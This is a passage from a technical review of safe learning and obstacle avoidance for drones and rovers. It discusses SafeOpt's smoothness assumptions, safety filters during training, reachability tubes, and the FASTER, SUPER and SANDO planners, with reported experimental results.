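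The experiment used a simulated quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times what its model assumed, in a constant wind equivalent to a tenth of gravity. The drone had to stay inside an egg-shaped space 1.2 m high while it learned how fast it could safely fly up and down. The first certificate allowed about 0.4 m/s at the centre, and the last allowed about 1.3 m/s (both speeds follow from the published parameters). The drone never left the certified region while learning. Because the wind was blowing from the start, the experiment tested learning under an inaccurate model rather than a change during flight.

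In a side result, the researchers found that when they pushed the drone into regions it had not visited, a model that ignored position predicted much better than one that included it. This makes sense if the wind is the same everywhere, because what the drone learns in one corner then holds in the others. But if a fan blows only near the floor, a model without position would average the windy and calm regions together. The designer has to decide which inputs matter before the drone takes off, and that decision is a form of prior knowledge about the new environment.

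When the model is so uncertain that no action passes the test, Fisac's drone falls back on its precomputed safe action. In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) propose a method that needs no such fallback. Their drone takes the action that would be safest in the best case the model allows. If that action doesn't work, the drone learns this and tries the next most promising one. They prove that, with high probability, a drone that samples often enough finds a safe action before it reaches the edge of the safe region.

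The paper describes its method as the first to guarantee safety through online learning without a prior model or a backup controller, but the method still needs a good deal of prior knowledge. The designer must supply a valid barrier function for a system whose dynamics are unknown, a limit on how fast the state can change, and a bound on how far the dynamics may depart from the Gaussian process's prior guess. In the quadrotor simulation, the drone also started with ten data points and the known relation between its position and velocity. It took about two seconds before it could always find a certified action.

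The method has so far flown a quadrotor only in simulation, and its weak point is sampling speed. The simulation took a new sample every 10 microseconds, while Wang and colleagues considered it an achievement to keep a single Gaussian process prediction under 20 milliseconds. Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting points at lower sampling rates, and the method sometimes failed, though less often than random exploration did.

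### Training with the filter switched on

In the free-fall flight, the safe controller's interventions slowed learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studies how a learner can adapt to its safety filter.

The filter uses a model to predict the drone's motion 0.4 s ahead. Before each action, it checks whether some sequence of controls starting with that action would keep the drone within its limits for that time and bring it to a region where a simple backup controller can keep it. The sequence must work for any model error within a given bound. If no such sequence exists, the filter replaces the learner's action with the nearest one that has one. This method avoids computing the safe set in advance, but the drone has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

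They changed the training in three ways. First, the filter corrects actions during training, and the learner records the action it proposed together with the result of the corrected one. It therefore learns how the drone behaves with the filter attached. Second, the learner loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction. Third, every practice flight starts from a state that the filter can certify as safe.

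The simulated task was a figure-eight that went slightly beyond the allowed space, so perfect tracking would have violated the constraints. With all three changes, the drone violated a constraint in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training and 67.0% in ordinary training with the most effective penalty for violations. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution. Filtered training also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a good score, but each step took five times as long to compute, so it reduced the amount of flying needed but not the computing time.

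The trained policy is safe only with its filter. When the researchers removed the filter after training, every version broke the constraints, including those that had been penalized each time the filter corrected them. If a change in the environment made the filter's model wrong, the drone would therefore be left with a policy that had never had to meet the constraints on its own.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, and had to choose a bound on the error between model and drone. The largest error they had measured was 0.1267, in the model's mixed units of position, speed and angle. They judged that this figure reflected outliers and used 0.0515 instead, the average error plus three standard deviations. The drone flew well, scoring up to 20% higher than with a policy trained without the filter or any penalty.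 But the bound was less than half the largest measured error, so the formal guarantee did not cover the real drone even before its environment changed.

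## A quadrotor tuning its own controller from a known safe setting

The drones in the fan experiment started with a model of their own motion and learned how wrong it was. A drone can also learn safely without such a model if someone knows one way of flying it that works. A flight controller usually has a few adjustable numbers, called gains, that set, for instance, how hard the drone leans towards its target. Good gains make the drone quick and smooth, but it can swing more and more widely until it crashes if the gains are bad. Engineers often tune gains by hand on the real machine. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) let a quadrotor tune its own, starting from a setting that flew poorly but stayed stable.

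### How SafeOpt chooses the next flight

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting in few trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, adds a safety rule. Every setting $a$ has an unknown score $f(a)$, and the drone can get a noisy measurement of it from one flight. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold $h$.

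The operator supplies at least one safe setting, the seed, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the setting. From the flights so far, the Gaussian process gives a lower bound $l_n(a)$ and an upper bound $u_n(a)$ on every score. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate the original rule for the set of settings that the drone may try:

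$$S_n=\bigcup_{a\in S_{n-1}}\{a' : l_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ge h\}.$$

In an invented example with exact measurements, the seed scores 10, the threshold is 4, and the score falls by at most 3 per unit change in the setting. The score 2 units away is therefore at least 10 − 6 = 4, so the drone may try any setting up to that distance. If it tries a setting 2 units away and scores 7, settings up to 1 unit further on are also safe to try. If it had scored 4, the worst that the assumption allows, the safe set would not have grown in that direction. With noisy measurements, the lower bound on the score replaces the measured score, so a seed with a lower bound of 8.5 makes only settings within 1.5 units safe to try.

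SafeOpt selects the next flight's setting from two kinds of safe setting. Some might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Others might enlarge the safe set, because a result as good as their upper bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. The algorithm picks whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds. Early on, it mostly tests the edge of the safe set, where the uncertainty is usually largest.

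If the bounds are right, the drone avoids unsafe settings with high probability and comes close to the best setting it can reach through safe ones. Suppose that, in the example, every setting between 4 and 5 units from the seed scores below the threshold. No valid certificate can extend across that gap, so the drone will never try the setting 11 units away, even if that setting would score 20.

### Thirty flights

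The quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move 1 m along one axis and settle there within a 5-second trial. It tuned two gains, one for its reaction to position error and one for damping its speed. The controller passed a desired tilt to the manufacturer's on-board software, which the researchers had no model of. The score combined position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The researchers set the threshold slightly below the starting controller's score, because the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring setting if the two were equal.

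There were 10,000 combinations to choose from, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The range deliberately included positive gains that would crash the drone. The drone started at (−0.4, −0.4), and lowering the gains further would have made it unstable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they saw as one more number to tune. They certified a setting as safe if its predicted performance minus two standard deviations exceeded the safety threshold. The smoothness assumption was then in the kernel, whose length scale of 0.05 meant that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly alter performance.

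The first trials were close to the start, the next ones spread out coarsely, and later ones clustered around the best gains. After 30 flights the drone moved quickly and smoothly, and it had never tried a setting that scored below the threshold. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun at (0.1, 0.1), where the drone is unstable.

The safety rule protects the drone only from dangers that the score reflects. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned a second controller, and in one test they defined safety by tracking error alone. The algorithm then classified as safe some settings that made the drone react very aggressively. Such settings can track well but amplify measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the test after a serious crash. They then also required the drone to rotate no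 faster than 0.5 rad/s, and modelled this second constraint with its own Gaussian process. The margin was narrow, since the manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4 rad/s, but the drone finished tuning without violating either constraint. More data on tracking error would probably not have prevented the crash, because the designer had not included the danger in what the drone measured.

### Using data from one speed at another

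The best gains for slow flight may be unsafe in fast flight. To carry data over, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a further input, called the context, which describes the conditions of the flight. The learner doesn't choose the context as it chooses gains; examples are the battery level, the weather or a required speed. With $z$ for the context, the kernel becomes a product,

$$k\big((a,z),(a',z')\big)=k_a(a,a')\,k_z(z,z'),$$

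so a flight is informative about another only if both the settings and the contexts are similar.

In the experiment, the drone flew in circles with a radius of 1 m, and the context was its speed. It first tuned its controller at 1 m/s, with limits of 0.2 m on the average tracking error and 0.5 rad/s on rotation. It then repeatedly moved to the highest speed for which the model could certify at least one setting, and tuned again. It reached 1.8 m/s, where even the best setting barely met the limit on tracking error. The best gains changed as the speed increased, because the aggressive response that worked at 1 m/s was unsafe at higher speeds.

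The kernel determines how large these steps can be. The researchers used a length scale of 0.25 m/s for speed. If the kernel is the same type as in their other experiments, the correlation between flights at 1 m/s and 1.1 m/s is 0.85, but it falls to 0.03 between 1 m/s and 1.8 m/s. One noise-free flight at 1 m/s is enough to certify the same setting at 1.1 m/s if the setting clears the threshold by at least 1.26 prior standard deviations. Certifying it at 1.25 m/s requires a margin of at least 3.6 standard deviations. The slow flights therefore provide almost no direct information about 1.8 m/s, so the drone also needed flights at speeds in between.

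This transfer works only if someone has listed the changing condition as an input and the drone can measure it. The kernel must not overestimate how similar two contexts are. Every context the drone encounters must also have at least one certified setting, which Berkenkamp and colleagues state as a formal assumption. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert. This is harder to avoid with wind than with speed, because the drone can raise its own speed in small steps but can't control how much the wind changes.

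Suppose the drone in the example, whose seed scores 10, moves to a gustier place where the score can fall by 6 per unit. The old certificate still covers settings 2 units away, but the score there could now be 10 − 12 = −2. Only settings within 1 unit are guaranteed to be safe. That distance assumes the seed still scores 10. If the wind lowers its score to 7, the safe distance shrinks to half a unit, and if the seed's score drops below 4, the drone has no known safe setting to start from.

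SafeOpt does not detect such a change by itself. The original version keeps the tightest bounds it has computed, so its safe set never shrinks. The practical version in the 2016 paper recomputes the bounds after each flight but always keeps the seed in the safe set. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) makes time an input to the kernel, which lets the model account for scores that drift. The method still needs safe starting settings and a valid limit on how irregular the drifting score can be.

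### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

In theory, the lower bound is the prediction minus $\beta_n$ standard deviations, where $\beta_n$ depends on the constant $B$ from the first section. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm is small for functions that have small values and vary slowly, as measured by the kernel.

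If two neighbouring settings have a kernel value of 0.9 between them, a function that equals 0.3 at both can have a norm as low as 0.31, while one that equals 0.3 at one and −0.3 at the other has a norm of at least 1.34. Any finite set of scores gives only such a lower limit, because the function may change more steeply between the measured points or beyond them. The drone therefore cannot determine $B$ from its flights alone.

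Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical $\beta_n$ with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The quadrotor flights used 2, so the theorem did not cover them. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant roughly limits the risk of each trial rather than that of the whole series. If the model is right, a setting exactly at the edge has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and thirty independent trials there would include an unsafe one about half the time. Many of the drone's trials were near the start or the optimum, so its real risk was presumably lower.

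To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated an artificial function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each way of choosing $\beta_n$. For the versions that computed $\beta_n$, they allowed a failure probability of 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 runs.

| Choice of $\beta_n$ | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
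| Computed with the true norm | 0 |

These counts come from a single function. In a separate test with 100 random functions and a constant of 2, the true function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of runs on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a real drone would fail, but they show that a plausible constant can be badly wrong.

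Setting $B$ very high doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals can become so wide that the algorithm never certifies anything beyond the seed. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that an engineer can't tell what counts as high, since nobody knows how to derive the norm from ordinary knowledge about a machine.

Their remedy, called LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose among safe settings. It certifies a setting as safe if $y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge h$, where $y$ is the last measurement, $E$ is a limit on the measurement error, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. If the seed measures 10 and the error is at most 1, the drone may try settings up to (10 − 1 − 4)/3 ≈ 1.7 units away. If $L$ and $E$ are right, this rule never certifies an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel. There is no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable set, but it performed well in the experiments.

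Researchers disagree about which assumption an engineer can judge. Berkenkamp and colleagues find a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant, while Fiedler and colleagues prefer the constant because it is simply a limit on slope. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the slope is just as unknown as the norm and about as hard to estimate. When a drone changes environment, LoSBO has the advantage that fewer assumptions must remain true, but it fails in the same way if the limit is set to 3 and the true slope is 6.

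Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from the data instead. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (2024), came with statistical guarantees for the estimate, and the 2025 paper proves that the resulting optimisation is safe. The proof still assumes that the true function belongs to the space defined by the chosen kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is also about estimating the norm from samples.

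Other recent work keeps this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the method to different kinds of noise but takes the norm as known. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the guarantee applies to the best approximation the kernel can express, which may differ from the real system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt in practice while it relies on a numerical limit on the norm. The problem was still open in September 2026, when the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) described the theory as often conservative and dependent on a known or estimated norm and the right kernel.

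### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

An engineer who can't write down how smooth the score is may be able to estimate it from records of similar tasks. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn the Gaussian process prior from data collected on earlier tasks, an approach called meta-learning. They combine a method designed to give reliable uncertainty estimates when data are scarce with a search for priors that comply with the safety requirement. On test functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made safe optimisation faster without compromising safety. The uncertainty method, from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (2021), can also build up its prior as tasks arrive one at a time, which would suit a drone that visits one site after another.

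A learned prior can only reflect the variation in the earlier tasks. Suppose that at four earlier sites the steepest falls in score were 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.4 per unit. A cautious learner assumes 3.4 and certifies settings within about 1.76 units of the seed. At a fifth site, where the score can fall by 6 per unit, the score at that distance could be about −0.6. This is slightly better than the result for the engineer who assumed 3, but still unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that estimating a slope limit from measurements requires taking those measurements safely first. Records from earlier tasks help only if those tasks were safe to fly or took place where a crash did not matter.

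*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from a source task to help a learner explore further from where it starts. A Gaussian process's predictions have low uncertainty only near its data, so a learner that starts from one known safe setting explores only nearby settings. Source data could reduce the uncertainty further away, but only where the two tasks are alike.

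### From settings to places on Mars

A drone can switch directly between any two controller settings, but a robot exploring physical locations has to travel through the places in between and may not be able to get back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted SafeOpt to this problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* and tested it on a simulated Mars rover.

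Their algorithm, SafeMDP, first uses the Gaussian process to find the set $S_t$ of states that should be safe in themselves. It then narrows this down to

$$\hat S_t=S_t\cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

The second term contains the states that the rover can reach in one step from its previous safe set $\hat S_{t-1}$. The third contains those from which it can return to that set, in any number of steps, through states in $S_t$. This return requirement is stricter than the first section's definition of the safe set, which only requires that the agent can stay safe from then on. A rover that cannot climb out of a smooth crater could stay there unharmed forever, but it could not explore any further.

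The terrain was a real height map of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, divided into 1 m squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the limit at 25° for caution. The rover had no height data in advance, only the assumption that nearby heights were similar, with a length scale of 14.5 m. Safety depended on direction, because a 0.5 m drop between neighbouring squares is harmless on the way down but is a 26.6° climb on the way back, which breaks the limit.

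The rover started on flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner of the map and a crater it could not leave in another. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version planned return routes but treated Mars as flat, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe spots, whether or not they could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

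Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) ran an earlier version of this test with 20 m squares in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their ordinary explorer quickly got stuck in a crater, while the safe one covered more ground even at a required safety level of 0.98. A level of 1 would have prevented any exploration.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP is safe with high probability, but the proof requires an interval of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on either side, with $\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. Even with $B=\gamma_t=1$, ten measurements and $\delta=0.05$, the interval is about 211 standard deviations on either side, so wide that the rover would hardly move. The researchers instead set $\beta_t$ to 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. They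 also had to tune the kernel for both safe and useful exploration at a resolution of 1 m, so the result is weaker evidence of how a rover would do on terrain for which nobody has tuned it.

The algorithm also assumes that each of the rover's moves ends exactly where planned and that the terrain stays the same. Neither assumption holds for a drone outdoors. It may fly downwind to a clearing and be unable to return because the wind has strengthened, even though the route is known and no obstacle has moved.

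## Drones that check sensed obstacles against precomputed motion

The safe set in the fan experiment held only for one empty room. A drone flying among unmapped trees can still use prior knowledge of its own motion, because it accelerates and brakes in much the same way over a field and in a wood, but it has to find the trees with its own sensors. In flight, it uses both kinds of knowledge to check whether a motion it is considering could touch anything it has sensed.

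*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this check to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent proposes a plan for the next few seconds. RTS works out every position the drone could reach while following the plan, and changes the plan if any of them overlaps an obstacle. Every plan ends with the drone hovering, so it always has a stopping manoeuvre available.

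### A tube of possible positions

The agent picks a velocity for the drone to reach instead of controlling the rotors directly. A formula then computes a smooth path from this choice and the drone's current velocity and acceleration. In the drone tests, the path reached the chosen velocity after 1.5 seconds and came to rest after 3. A conventional controller steered the drone along the path.

Shao and colleagues computed two things before any flight. The first was the set of all positions the formula can produce, divided into short time intervals and stored as zonotopes, which are symmetrical, flat-faced shapes that a computer can quickly add together and test for overlap. The second was a bound on how far the drone strays from its path. To find it, they simulated the drone following the most extreme paths from the most extreme starting states, using a detailed model with twelve dimensions,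 three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. They then drew boxes that cover the resulting errors and the drone's body.

Let $p(t,k)$ be the planned position at time $t$ if the agent makes choice $k$, $E(t)$ the error box, $B(t)$ the space that the drone really occupies, and $O$ an obstacle. The prior knowledge is the claim that, for every plan,

$$B(t)\subseteq p(t,k)+E(t)\quad\text{for all } t \text{ up to the stop},$$

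and the check in flight is whether

$$\big(p(t,k)+E(t)\big)\cap O=\emptyset\quad\text{for all } t \text{ up to the stop and every sensed obstacle } O.$$

If both hold, the drone misses the obstacle. The shapes $p(t,k)+E(t)$, taken together, form a tube around the planned path.

In an invented example, the drone's body reaches 0.2 m from its centre and its tracking error is at most 0.3 m, so the tube extends 0.5 m to each side. The check rejects a plan that passes 0.4 m from a trunk and accepts one that passes 0.6 m away. Researchers can compute the tube without knowing where the trunk is. The Hamilton-Jacobi method of the fan experiment requires a new safe set for each new obstacle, whereas here the drone only compares the obstacle with a tube it already has.

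### One second of planning

The simulated drone made a new plan every second. While it flew the current plan, it predicted where it would be at the end of that second, and the agent proposed what to do from there. The program then looked up the tube for the proposal and checked whether it touched any nearby obstacle. If it did, the program sampled other choices of $k$, tested them in order of distance from the agent's choice, and took the first that passed. If none passed in time, the drone continued its previous plan, which ended in a stop.

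The drone is provably safe because it starts at rest in a safe place and begins a new plan only if the whole plan, including braking, has passed the check. Otherwise it finishes a plan that passed earlier. An agent with random weights is therefore as safe as a trained one. The program stores each plan the agent proposes with the outcome of the plan the drone flew, so the agent can learn from unsafe proposals that the drone never carried out.

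In the test, a simulated Hummingbird, the lighter of the two models in the fan experiment, had to fly through a 100 m tunnel with randomly placed obstacles. The agent received the drone's velocity, the direction of the goal, and the distance to the nearest surface along 29 lines of sight, up to 10 m. Shao and colleagues trained it on 2,000 runs and evaluated it on 500 more. They compared it with a learning agent without a safeguard, a version of RTS with a short list of permitted plans, and an older method called RTD. RTD uses the same kind of safety check but no learning, and its best version relied on a hand-tuned route planner.

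| Method | Reached the goal | Stopped safely | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning with RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Learning with RTS, short list of plans | 71.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| RTD with hand-tuned route planner | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% |
| RTD with the learner's reward | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Learning without a safeguard | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 100% collision rate reflects the reward more than a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. The drone lost 2 points at each step and gained half a point for every metre per second of speed towards the goal, with further losses near obstacles. At 2 m/s towards the goal, it therefore lost a net point per step before any obstacle penalties. The published reward has no separate penalty for a crash, and a crash ended the run, so the agent learned to crash early and stop losing points. In a car test in the same paper, the unprotected agent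 collided in only 17.6% of the evaluation runs and reached the goal in the rest.

The 0% is also less surprising than it looks, because the simulated drone followed the same model the researchers used to compute the error boxes. The gap between 83.4% and the 76.2% that RTD reached with a hand-tuned planner is a better measure of what learning added, though RTD earned slightly more reward on average.

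The drone also relied heavily on its safeguard, which intervened 90.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the car test. Its policy would probably be dangerous without the safeguard, like the policies that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a filter. This reliance may be acceptable for a drone that moves from a field to a wood, because the safeguard's guarantee doesn't depend on whether the agent has encountered trees before. If the policy is poorly suited to the new environment, the drone stops more often and reaches fewer goals.

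### Treating unseen space as solid

RTS assumes the drone can sense every obstacle within some fixed distance. In the tunnel test, the drone flew at up to 5 m/s, so a 3-second plan could cover at most 15 m, and the drone could fly another 5 m while computing the plan. A sensor with a range of 20 m would cover both distances if nothing blocked its view. But in a wood, every trunk hides whatever is behind it, so the drone has to assume something about the space it can't see.

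*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) uses the cautious assumption that unseen space is solid in its Hamilton-Jacobi calculation of the safe set. At the start, only a small area around the vehicle counts as free, so the safe set is small. It grows as the sensor reveals more free space.

If nothing moves, the known free area can only grow, so an old safe set is always contained in the newer one. A slow computer therefore makes the vehicle slower but not less safe. The full calculation took 46 s per update on average for a simulated car with a camera and one of the two route planners tested. Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this to 0.6 s by warm-starting each update and recalculating only near newly seen space. The faster method wrongly excluded about 0.5% of the states from the safe set.

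They tested the method on simulated cars and on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. In one simulation, a planner that had learned to steer from camera images drove the robot into a door frame it could barely see past. With the safe controller added, the robot turned on the spot to look around before going through. The real TurtleBot hit a chair without the safe controller but avoided it with the controller on.

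This would be harder on a drone. The vehicle models in these tests had three or four dimensions, while Herbert and colleagues needed two minutes per update for a ten-dimensional drone model, even with their shortcuts. The TurtleBot's task was also easier than it appears, because the researchers had mapped the room beforehand to avoid mapping delays and errors. They gave the robot only the parts of the map that its camera would have seen.

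### A fast plan and a backup

The opposite assumption, that unseen space is free, lets a drone fly towards its goal at full speed until it sees an obstacle in its way. By then it may be too close to stop. The drone in the first section, which reacted in 0.2 s, braked at 5 m/s² and could see 8 m ahead, could stop in time from 8 m/s but hit the tree at 10 m/s.

A drone that plans only in known free space often flies more slowly than its braking ability requires. Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) explain in *FASTER* that, for safety, each plan has to end in a stop inside the known space. When that space is small, the drone starts to slow down early in the plan, and does so again in the new plan that replaces it.

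FASTER avoids this by making two plans at every step. The first leads towards the goal through both known free space and unseen space, so it can be long and fast. The second branches off from a point on the first and stops within the known free space. The drone flies the first plan only as far as the branching point. If it has not found a new pair of plans by then, it follows the second and stops. Tordesillas and colleagues prove that the part of the first plan the drone flies is also in known free space.

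The drone assumes that unseen space is free when it chooses where to head, but solid when it chooses which motion to commit to, so it can always stop within the space it has seen to be free. If it sees 8 m of free space and the branching point is 1 m ahead, it must be able to stop in the remaining 7 m, which limits it to about 8.4 m/s at that point. It can fly close to this limit instead of braking for a wall that probably isn't there. With FASTER, a real drone flew at up to 7.8 m/s among obstacles it had no map of, about twice as fast as with the developers' previous methods. MIT News reported a similar gain in simulated forests, where drones finished their routes about twice as quickly as with traditional planners.

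Planning a route as if unknown space were free can also lead a drone into dead ends. In *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles*, Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues (2017) used a cautious planner that chose intermediate goals when the direct way was blocked. In their simulations, this worked better than the standard approach of following an optimistic route. They also flew the system in a dense forest, where it updated its map and plan four times a second.

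### SUPER

The University of Hong Kong's SUPER, which does not learn, is a much faster drone that uses the same two plans. According to HKU (2025), it weighs 1.5 kg, measures 280 mm between opposite rotors, and carries a lidar, which uses laser light to measure distances of up to 70 m. It has flown at over 20 m/s and navigated dense forest at night, and it can avoid obstacles as thin as 2.5 mm, such as twigs and power lines. It does all its sensing and computing on board.

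The long range matters because a drone with the brakes from the example would need 44 m of clear view to fly at 20 m/s. SUPER also plans directly on the points that the lidar measures, which reduces the computing time between detecting a branch and reacting to it.

In *SUPER*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit FASTER with the original two-plan idea. They have published their code, but warn that the code has many parameters, perhaps too many, and needs careful tuning to perform well. These settings are also prior knowledge, because an engineer chose them for particular places and speeds. They may need changing when the drone moves to a different kind of forest.

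SUPER's published success rate is 99.63%, or about one failure in 270 trials. HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours* instead quotes the team on a "100 per cent success rate in tough tests", so the two figures can't describe the same set of trials. A success rate also belongs to the obstacles in the test as much as to the drone. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, show how much this matters in a simulated forest of cylinders, where they compared several planners at up to 5 m/s. When the cylinders covered 10% of the ground, FASTER succeeded in 90% of runs. At 20% coverage it succeeded in 70%. (A failure here means that the drone did not reach the goal without a collision, so some of these drones may simply have got stuck.)

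SANDO, the paper's own planner, succeeded in all ten runs at each density, but ten runs are weak evidence of reliability. A planner that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about 1 time in 18.

Kondo and colleagues also criticise SUPER for giving up certainty to gain speed. FASTER rejects any plan that leaves a corridor of free space. SUPER uses soft constraints, which means it adds a penalty for leaving the corridor to the total it minimises when choosing a plan. In a simple standardised test with fixed obstacles, SUPER computed plans the fastest, but some of its plans broke the limits. In the simulated forest, SANDO needed less computing time. The critics are not neutral, since two of them also worked on FASTER and their own planner competes with SUPER. Still, the distinction is real, because a penalty discourages unsafe plans without ruling them out.

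Other groups have begun to use SUPER's code, apparently including Aniket Bera's team at Purdue University, whose drone follows a person through a forest. Bera's 44-second video shows the drone flying between tree trunks without GPS or a prior map, according to Hindustan Times. Bera first said that his team had built every layer of the system from scratch. The news site DroneXL then noticed the names of SUPER and FAST-LIO, another Hong Kong tool, on the drone's display. Bera acknowledged using open-source tools but said that the planning and perception algorithms were his team's own, and promised a research paper. The video shows that the drone could make the flight, but not how many attempts the team needed or how often the drone crashed.

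### Branches, people and wind

Both plans come from the same map of free space, so having a second plan doesn't help when the map is wrong. If the sensor misses a thin branch, the drone marks the space as free and may route its backup plan through the branch. The proofs for RTS and for the method of Bajcsy and colleagues assume accurate sensing, so they don't cover such errors.

Sensors can also detect an obstacle but measure its size incorrectly. Kondo and colleagues point out that a drone's sensors usually capture only one face of an object. A fallen trunk viewed from its end looks like a small disc, so the drone may plan a path through the space that the rest of the trunk occupies.

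Moving obstacles undermine the idea of known free space itself. FASTER and SUPER assume that a place they have once seen as free stays free. A person can walk into the backup path after the drone has checked it, or walk up to the drone after it has stopped. SANDO treats each moving obstacle as larger the further ahead the drone plans. If an obstacle reaches $h$ from its centre and moves at no more than $v_{\max}$, the drone's centre must keep a distance at time $t$ of more than

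$$h+v_{\max}t+\varepsilon+d$$

along at least one axis, where $\varepsilon$ allows for errors in the measured position and $d$ for the drone's own size.

For the real flights, the researchers assumed obstacles no faster than 0.6 m/s and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 m. For an obstacle with $h=0.25$ m and a drone with $d=0.45$ m, the required distance two seconds ahead is 2.2 m. Allowing for a cyclist at 5 m/s would increase this to 11 m, which leaves hardly any room to fly in a wood. If the designer sets the limit at 0.6 m/s and a cyclist appears, the guarantee no longer holds, as with the drone in the fan's wind.

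The drone must also notice in time that something is moving. SANDO completed all twelve of its real flights among moving obstacles, but on one it recognised an obstacle only 1.2 s before the closest approach. Over the next 2.5 s, 78% of its attempts to find a new plan failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. Late detection was also the main cause of collisions in simulations where the drone had to find obstacles with its own sensors. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee lasts only until the drone reaches the end of its current plan, because something could later move into the place where it is hovering.

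The drone also carries a precomputed bound on its tracking error, which wind can make it exceed. The tube in the earlier example allowed an error of 0.3 m. If wind pushes the drone 0.5 m towards the trunk on a plan that passes at 0.6 m, its centre comes within 0.1 m of the trunk and its body hits the tree. This can happen even when the drone has sensed the tree and the plan has passed the check. RTS does not compare the real tracking error with the bound, although a test like the one Fisac and colleagues used could probably do this.

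Shao and colleagues acknowledge the assumptions behind their bound. Their drone model leaves out air resistance, so it is valid only up to 5 m/s, a quarter of SUPER's speed. They also sampled only the extreme plans and starting states, where they expected the largest errors. They prove that expectation correct for a simplified one-dimensional model but assume it for the whole drone. They ran all their tests in simulation.

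Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute the reachable positions from recorded motion instead of a model. This makes it easier to prepare for a drone whose equations nobody has written down. In simulated tests on several robots, including a six-rotor drone in wind, their method outperformed RTS and other safe learning methods. The designer must still supply a fixed bound on the noise and a limit on how abruptly the motion can change from one state to the next, and the robot must be able to brake to a stop.

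The recordings were made before the flight, so they reflect the conditions at that time. The method does not handle a sudden change in the noise, such as a gust stronger than any in the data. Selim and colleagues note that other techniques can detect such a change, after which the drone could compute new reachable sets. Until then, it would check the trees it senses against reachable sets based on how it flew under the earlier conditions.

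## Flight policies trained in simulation and flown among real trees

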